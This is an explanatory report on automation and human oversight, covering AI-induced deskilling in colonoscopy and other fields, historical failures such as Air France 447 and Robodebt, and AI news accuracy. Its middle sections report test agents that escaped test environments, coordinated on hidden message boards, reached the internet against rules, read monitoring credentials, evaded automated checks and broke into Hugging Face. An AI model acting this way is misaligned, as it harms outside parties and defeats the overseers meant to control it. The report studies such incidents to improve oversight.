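In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

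*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The examination date determined whether the system was on or off, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

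The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy as before (about 0.06).

The study had no control group of doctors who never used AI, and the centres' caseload rose from 795 to 1,382 colonoscopies at the same time. This was mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. The study can't test this directly because it has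 no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The decline was also uneven. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of it. Among the 14 men, detection fell by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

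With the AI system on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their unaided rate before they had the system. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already suffered from using it. But a heavier workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

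Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose it in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggested that doctors who get used to AI are less motivated and focused without it. They cited an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. If so, the study is evidence that people stop using a skill rather than lose it, which would still matter to the patients whose adenomas were missed.

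### Studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. In 5,013 colonoscopies, it measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

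| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. After its removal, neither group was measurably better or worse than at the start, though this doesn't prove there was no effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from roughly a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise, so a decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and almost two years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill in that group.

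Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish results to timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Any deskilling may therefore be temporary, as one would expect if doctors had kept the skill but stopped using it. Another possible explanation is that AI made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little to become dependent.

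A Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a single centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Its doctors worked both with and without AI for three years, much as the Polish doctors did for three months, but their unaided detection didn't decline. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the system was introduced seemed to improve. Pedersen and colleagues point out a weakness of the study, which is that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

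Drawing on the same data, Henry and East (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. Doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI but only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura points out that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would be unlikely to need AI to see them. He thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the study didn't measure. This explanation seems more plausible than doctors overlooking so many large tumours, but only a randomised comparison could settle the question. Okumura also writes that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in period, population and method to support definitive conclusions.

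Nobody has yet repeated the Polish study with a control group. Together, the three studies are consistent with AI causing a temporary decline in skill, but also with AI having no effect on skill.

### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

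The pilots were still good at controlling the aircraft by hand. Only 2 of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off, yet during the arrival they stayed on course in 47 of 48 tests without those aids. There were some signs of decline. They missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 10% of tests, compared with 2% when the autopilot was flying.

Navigation was harder. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of where the aircraft is and where it should be going is "flat-out intellectual work". A flight computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and decides when to turn, but Casner and colleagues asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons instead. All had learned to do this, but none had kept practising. Nearly all could find the beacon, but in 5 of 32 tests they strayed from the assigned altitude, by an average of 4,686 feet.

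Casner and colleagues also tested whether pilots could recognise a fault by secretly disabling the warning system and then making instruments fail. One was a common-cause failure, in which a blockage made every airspeed display in the cockpit wrong. The researchers report that pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with navigation and fault-finding than with hand-flying.

Since nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, the study can't prove that they had lost any skill. An older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer makes a loss more likely. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well, but their ability to recall procedures, do mental calculations and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, it is a problem for oversight,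 because recognising abnormal situations seems to be one of the skills that fade faster.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying, and 7% of the time when they flew without any aids. Those whose minds wandered less under automation tended to do better on the thinking tasks without it. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they follow closely what the automation is doing, for example by checking its calculations themselves. If so, the oversight paradox is too pessimistic, because supervising can itself be a kind of practice. But a correlation among 16 pilots is weak evidence, and perhaps the better navigators found it easier to pay attention.

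### Learning with AI

People who are still learning have no earlier skill to return to. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), secondary-school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with an AI tutor and then took an exam without it. An article in Social Europe reports that the pupils did much better during practice but worse in the exam than pupils who had never used the tutor. Pupils who used another version, which gave hints but no answers, did no worse in the exam than those who had no tutor.

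Without the exam, a teacher would have seen only the practice scores and concluded that the answer-giving tutor was working well. The hints version shows that AI needn't harm learning, though this doesn't mean it helps pupils learn more.

In a study published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among programmers learning an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), learners who had the AI write code for them scored 17% lower on comprehension, while those who asked it about concepts scored above 65%. The contrast is suggestive, but curious or capable programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts, and they would probably do better on the test anyway.

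*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* also describes a ten-week experiment by Jošt and colleagues, which has the same problem. Among 32 undergraduates learning the web-programming tool React, those who relied more on AI acquired less skill. AI may have held them back, or struggling students may have turned to it more often.

In medicine, the evidence on trainees is more favourable to AI, but thin. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. It calls the effect on their later unaided performance the priority for future research. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that later performance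 was better among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study covered only six doctors and didn't assign them to a type of training at random.

AI seems to do less harm to trainee doctors than to the Turkish pupils, though no study has compared the two directly. This may be because a colonoscopy trainee with AI still has to steer the camera, examine the bowel wall and decide what to do about each mark on the screen, while a pupil who copies an answer has nothing left to do.

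Some people may never get the chance to learn. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that companies have traditionally given new programmers routine work such as fixing bugs, which is the work AI automates most easily. It adds that companies won't expect programmers who started in 2025 to do senior-level design until 2030 to 2035, so they could spend years training people badly before they noticed a shortage of experts. Nobody can yet have followed these programmers for long enough to test this argument.

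*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better data may be slow to arrive. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people, but they show people using the skills they have and can't show whether they are acquiring new ones. The paper finds that in experiments AI often improves immediate performance while leaving later unaided ability the same or worse, depending on how people use it. It doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning across society.

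### Better results while the system is on

The case for using AI rests on what people achieve with it, and some of that evidence is stronger than any evidence on deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the Swedish MASAI trial, in which more than 105,000 women had breast screening either with AI support or with the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

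Finding more cancers could mean finding harmless ones, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it is clearly not a sign that AI-supported screening missed more cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no increase in false alarms. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

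These analyses also did not test how well radiologists read mammograms without AI afterwards. The 44% reduction in reading helps a health service with too few radiologists, but it also gives them less practice. The trial's results so far do not show whether a radiologist who reads fewer mammograms for ten years would still be excellent.

AI can also help new workers catch up with experienced ones. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Liu and colleagues report that agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Agents who had the assistant and two months of experience did about as well as agents who had more than six months of experience but no assistant. The most skilled agents gained only a little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

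The new agents who matched more experienced colleagues with the assistant's help may not have learned more, just as the Turkish pupils' practice scores didn't prove that they had. Outages are a better test because agents have to work without the assistant. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that agents who had used it kept some of their improvement during outages, which supports their view that it helped people learn. Customer support may be unusually suited to this kind of learning, because agents see a good reply many times and can soon write it themselves.

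### How often people must work unaided

Suppose that AI makes people better at a task while it is on but worse when it is off. Whether they do better overall depends on how much of their work they do without it. AI improves the average as long as the share of unaided work stays below this threshold:

```
threshold = gain with AI ÷ (gain with AI + loss without AI)
```

Both the gain and the loss are relative to how well people did before they had AI. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of colonoscopy, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found a gain of 8.1 percentage points. If the Polish loss of 6 points is real, AI raises average detection as long as doctors do less than 57% of colonoscopies without it (8.1 ÷ 14.1). But if Budzyń and colleagues are right that the doctors in those trials had already become worse at working unaided, the true gain is smaller. If those doctors had also lost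 6 points, the gain would be 2.1 points (8.1 − 6) and the threshold would fall to 26% (2.1 ÷ 8.1).

A hospital whose system is down for three days a year is far below either threshold. On these figures, it should use the AI system even if doing so makes its doctors worse at working without it. In the Polish centres, by contrast, the trial's schedule meant that doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced.

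However, an average gives every case equal weight. An airline pilot rarely has to navigate without the flight computer, but when she does, it may be in bad weather with several instruments broken and hundreds of passengers on board. For a task like that, even a small loss of skill could outweigh years of slightly better routine performance. Many people may also have to work unaided at the same time, for example when a model shared by many hospitals goes down.

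Counting only the hours when an AI system is off also leaves out the skill people need to oversee it while it is running. A radiologist checking the system's results needs her own skill whenever the system is wrong. How much a loss of skill matters therefore depends on the system's error rate as well as its outages.

The three effects on skill also differ in how long the harm lasts. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, doctors who have merely stopped using a skill may recover it soon after the AI system is gone. Pilots who have forgotten how to navigate by radio beacon can retrain. A hospital whose younger radiologists never learned to read scans without AI would need years to train them, and teachers who still have the skill.

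## Accidents and incidents in which people had to recognise danger

Researchers running an experiment know which recommendations are wrong, but in an accident nobody knows this beforehand, and the people on duty may have only minutes to work it out. For each case below, we can ask who saw the danger, what signs alerted them, whether they had the power to act, and how long it took. Public inquiries answer these questions for three of the older cases, which predate today's AI, but most of the answers for the AI incidents of 2026 come from the companies involved.

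### Minutes to decide

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker that received the satellite data, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. After about five minutes he reported a false alarm. He told The Washington Post in 1999 that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Radar operators had also seen no missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

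Petrov couldn't launch or stop anything himself, but he decided what warning went up the chain of command. In a 2013 BBC interview, he put the odds that he was right at about even and said he relaxed only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. He also thought that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey orders, might have reported an attack. No Soviet inquiry into the night is public, so this account comes largely from his own memory.

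A simple rule requiring radar to confirm any launch would have led to the same conclusion that Petrov reached that night. People often cite his case as proof that a human should have the last word, but it is at least as good an argument for having a second source of information that doesn't share the first one's faults.

The crew of Air France flight 447 also had only minutes to recognise the danger. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice blocked the probes that measure the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the two co-pilots noticed almost at once that they had lost their speed readings. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds,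 and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned after about a minute and a half but didn't identify the problem either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The controls worked throughout, and the speed readings were wrong for no more than about a minute. The crew could have saved the aircraft, but they never understood what was happening to it. The stall warning may have misled them. It stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computer rejected it as invalid, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The BEA also found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. That practice might have helped them overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

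### People who were right and had no power

From 1999 the UK Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches soon found shortfalls they couldn't explain. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him for roughly £26,000 and won in 2007. The case left him with legal costs of £321,000 and bankrupted him.

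Subpostmasters knew their own tills and customers, so they had good reason to suspect the Horizon software. But their contracts made them liable for losses, they couldn't see Fujitsu's records of known errors, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The High Court did not rule until December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so.

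Some people inside the Post Office could have acted much sooner. Sir Wyn Williams found in the first volume of his public inquiry's report (2025) that some employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained the "fiction" that its data was always accurate.

For years the subpostmasters had no way to compare what they had found. Many remember helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. This began to change in 2009, when the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters and others recognised their own experiences in them.

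In Australia, the government removed a human check that had caught errors. Officials had long compared the income that people on benefits reported with their tax records. When the two didn't match, an officer investigated, for instance by contacting the employer. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, a computer divided a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any difference from the income they had reported as a likely debt, unless they could prove otherwise.

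Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 for each fortnight she was on benefits. An officer who phoned her former employer would have found the mistake quickly.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that people at several levels had seen the fault. Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that the law didn't permit debts based on income averaging. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, warned her superiors that people were receiving demands for money they didn't owe. From March that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal against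 these rulings or apply them to anyone else.

The lawyers could only advise, Taylor could only complain, and Carney could cancel only one debt at a time. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme, but they relied on averaging until November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. Better training in automation bias would have done little to help those people, because the staff and outsiders who understood the fault had no power to correct it.

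### Norsk Hydro goes back to paper

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, lost much of its computer network overnight on 18–19 March 2019 to ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Staff put up paper notices at the entrances telling colleagues not to connect any device to the network. Plants that could run by hand switched to manual operation, helped by experienced workers who remembered how to do the job without computers. The company refused to pay and restored its systems from backups.

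A week later, Hydro reported that its extruded aluminium division was producing 70% to 80% of its normal output, except for the building systems unit, which was almost at a standstill. The fallback limited the damage, but the attack still cost the company several hundred million kroner.

Nobody needed expert judgement to recognise the encrypted files, but Hydro failed at the harder task of noticing the intruders before they struck. According to Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, an employee had opened an infected email attachment about three months earlier. A fallback can therefore work even when detection has failed, so it usefully complements human oversight. But it needs people who know the older method, and an organisation may not be able to hire them at short notice, as several US states found in 2020 when they needed programmers who knew the old language COBOL.

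### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board that OpenAI had not meant them to have (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them took part in the attack.

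Hugging Face found the intruders while they were still active. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged a suspicious combination of signals. The company's staff then contained the attack. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, later said the security team had seen a great many attempts at once, some of them clumsy, a pattern unlike that of any ordinary human attacker.

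Still, the agents were inside for about two and a half days, over a weekend. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for security chiefs, writes on the site of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that each early probe was too minor to trigger an escalation. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* likewise reports that several monitoring tools had produced signals, but nobody had prioritised them highly enough to see the whole attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

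Hugging Face also had to improvise a fallback. Its staff first tried to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety rules blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely available model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. They now advise others to test such a model before they need it.

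OpenAI had much more warning. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives this sequence:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test of hacking ability, and the on-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop.
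- **5 July:** After the agents' activity has knocked out a shared software service, responders discover that someone has gained administrator access to it. They take the service offline and rebuild it.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its hacking tests.
- **11–13 July:** Agents attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected.
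- **19 July:** Another alert leads OpenAI's responders to investigate unusual activity in its research systems.
- **20 July:** They find Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of them, and the companies realise that they may be investigating the same incident.

On 27 June the responders knew about the message board and could have stopped the test, but they judged that what they saw was tolerable. After the July outage, according to the report, the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, although an internal OpenAI team had seen the message board in May.

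OpenAI found the connection partly by luck. The alert of 19 July was about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which were not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. If those agents had not misbehaved, the company might have taken longer to learn what the other agents had done.

### Disputes about who noticed

The companies' first statements made OpenAI's detection sound quicker than later accounts do. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. But according to Reuters' sources, cited in The Standard's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement, at least a week after the agent had begun trying to escape. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't say which. OpenAI's later timeline supports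 most of Reuters' account. The July statement is accurate only in that an internal alert started the investigation.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, has since found an even earlier sign. Agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to the platform as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, though nothing indicates that they succeeded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* adds that OpenAI had disclosed part of that day's activity and acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them.

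METR can't establish who noticed what inside OpenAI, because its investigators looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that, except where noted, no redaction withheld anything important to its conclusions. The dates in the list above therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's own account. This is one reason METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, a proposal described by The Decoder.

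### Whether faster alerts would have helped

OpenAI has since introduced software that monitors the agents' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the team had already received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and another would have helped only if somebody had responded to it differently.

The more promising change is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In June, the test continued unless someone decided to stop it. The new rule makes a tired or uncertain responder less likely to let an activity continue.

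A later incident suggests that the new rule may not have worked as intended. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the breach and other incidents. The complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent escaping its test environment within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested this claim.

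Monitoring can also fail along with the systems it watches. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If the agents had used those credentials to silence the tool, the break-in would have compromised both the systems and their monitoring, a common-cause failure. The article also notes that the agents put less effort into avoiding human reviewers than into evading automated checks. Human review therefore has some value as a different kind of check, although agents that expected it might try harder to deceive the reviewers.

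### A wiki moderator, a health portal and an open-source maintainer

The moderator of a little-visited German programming wiki noticed posts by OpenAI's agents more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been using the wiki as another message board since May. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that the moderator first saw the posts on 2 June, when they looked like spam. The moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. At one stage the agents created about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100. The edits stopped on 22 June, and clearing up took another five weeks.

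The moderator had good information, because many of the posts came from accounts that called themselves agents, and about half used names that suggested a link to OpenAI. But the software could post faster than the moderator could delete pages by hand, and deleting them did nothing to stop the tests that were producing the posts. OpenAI could have stopped the tests. If outsiders had had a way to report agents to the company running them, the posts might have served as an early warning rather than just a nuisance on an obscure website.

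In June, agents accessed the Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 72 to 101 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI knew. Even capable government staff can't protect a system from a danger that only a foreign company knows about.

During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, malicious code reached the maintainer of an open-source software project, who rejected it. Maintainers decide which outside contributions become part of a project, so this one didn't need to persuade a manager or find out who was behind the code. A maintainer can also block code before it is added, whereas the wiki moderator could only remove pages after they appeared. Such review works as long as contributions arrive slowly enough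 for somebody to read them.

### What a handful of cases can show

People remember these cases because something went badly wrong or nearly did, so the cases can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often. For its report on flight 447, the BEA examined thirteen earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. Few of those crews followed the official procedure, but none of the flights ended in an accident. Pilots usually cope with this failure, but anyone who looked only at flight 447 would conclude that they can't.

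Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of obscure historical events. Those who learned how an event had ended thought that ending had been more likely all along, and didn't realise how much the knowledge had influenced them. The alert of 27 June now looks decisive because we know what happened on 11 July. To judge the on-call staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had come to nothing. If only one of a thousand alerts came from a real attack, stopping a test for each would mean 999 needless interruptions. OpenAI, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), was suitably cautious in admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

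When an overseer corrects a bad instruction and nothing happens, nobody opens an inquiry, so these successes are rarely recorded. The public didn't hear about Petrov until the 1990s, and the maintainer's refusal might have gone unnoticed if it hadn't happened during a government test. Case studies therefore probably make human oversight look worse than it is.

Failures can go unrecorded too, so the missing cases don't all favour human overseers. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, gives the same figures. METR has separately documented 44 incidents involving agents from several developers. These counts use different definitions and can't be compared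 directly, but they suggest that published reports leave out some cases.

### Comparing detection times

Estimates of how long an organisation took to recognise danger depend heavily on the starting point. OpenAI identified its agents' connection to the breach nine days after the attack began, 23 days after the June alert, and about eight weeks after an internal team first saw the message board. The nine-day figure is the fairest measure of how long the company took to identify this attack, but the eight-week figure better measures how long it took to grasp that its agents were out of control.

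The longest delays in these cases mostly came after somebody had recognised the danger. Subpostmasters suspected Horizon almost from the start, and government lawyers objected to Robodebt before it began. More vigilant staff would have made little difference in either case. On Flight 447, by contrast, the crew could have acted at any moment if they had understood the problem. Norsk Hydro is another exception, because intruders went unnoticed for months and the company's ability to work by hand mattered more than its ability to detect them.

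| Case | Who saw the danger | What told them | Power to act | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile alarm, 1983 | Petrov, who judged the alarm false | Too few missiles, no radar confirmation, distrust of a new system | Yes, over the warning he passed on | About 5 minutes |
| Air France 447, 2009 | The crew saw the lost speed readings but never identified the stall | Instruments and a stall warning | Yes | Never; impact after 4 minutes 23 seconds |
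| Post Office Horizon | Subpostmasters, and some Post Office staff | Shortfalls they couldn't explain; known errors | Subpostmasters no, managers yes | Nearly 20 years |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, a compliance officer, a tribunal member | The law and individual cases | Only to advise, complain or cancel single debts | About 5 years |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Staff, once the ransomware struck | Encrypted files | Yes, with manual work as a fallback | About 3 months to detect; most extrusion output back a week later |
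| July 2026 breach, at Hugging Face | Security staff | AI-sorted alerts and many simultaneous attempts | Yes | About 2.5 days to contain |
| July 2026 breach, at OpenAI | An internal team, then on-call responders | Agents' messages, internet access and alerts | Yes, but they let the test continue | 9 days from the attack, about 8 weeks from the first sighting |
| German wiki, 2026 | A volunteer-scale effort by one moderator | Posts that looked like spam | Could delete pages but not stop the agents | 20 days from first sighting to last edit |
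| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI, then the Australian government | For the government, a notification | The government had no chance to respond until it knew | 72 to 101 days until the government knew |
| Open-source project, 2026 | The maintainer | Review of the submitted code | Yes, by refusing it | Before the code became part of the project |

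## Surveys and usage records on how people inform themselves through AI

Petrov and the crew of flight 447 had instruments in front of them, but members of the public usually learn of a danger second-hand and can't judge it or act on it until a report reaches them. Some people now get such reports through an AI system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, though far fewer use it for news.

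### From event to reader

Suppose a water company finds bacteria in one district's supply and publishes a notice telling people there to boil their tap water. A resident asks a chatbot whether the water is safe. The chatbot searches the web, picks a few pages and writes a short answer.

The warning can fail at several points. The company may publish it late, or on a page the chatbot can't read. The chatbot may find last year's notice, which ended with an all-clear, or find the right notice but leave out which district it covers. The resident may accept the answer without opening the notice and never discover the mistake.

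People get information from neighbours, the radio and phone alerts as well as from chatbots. If a whole town relied on the same chatbot alone, one bad summary would be a common-cause failure. The risk therefore depends on how often AI answers are wrong, how many people depend on them, and how many check them.

### How often assistants get the news wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran an audit with the BBC for its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

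They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), for example a link to a page that didn't support the claim, which makes an answer harder to check but doesn't make it false. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, and these matter most to someone who wants to know whether the water is safe. Another problem, found in 14% of answers, was a lack of important context. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, far more than the others, but all four assistants had inaccuracies in 18% to 22%.

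The assistants did worst on the kind of question people ask in an emergency. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The earthquake had struck about two months earlier, but death tolls rise for days, and assistants often mix articles from different dates. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006.

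The assistants also refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, which included extra ones that individual broadcasters had added. One BBC journalist complained that an assistant had filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". That is often the accurate answer in the first hours of an emergency.

Public broadcasters, which compete with AI assistants for audiences, supplied the audit's questions and judges. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. Nobody rated ordinary news articles by the same standard, so we can't tell how much worse the assistants were than those articles.

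The results are also more than a year old, and assistants had already been improving. The BBC had done a smaller audit in December 2024, and between the two rounds the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop could be due to chance, given samples of 362 and 237 answers. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly.

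AI errors may also damage trust in the organisations that issue warnings. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. A water company could similarly lose credibility if a chatbot misreported its notice.

### How many people rely on AI for news, and how many check it

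In a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, 10% said they use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source (Reuters Institute, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026). Press Gazette (2026) reports that chatbot use for news isn't rising in the United Kingdom or the United States.

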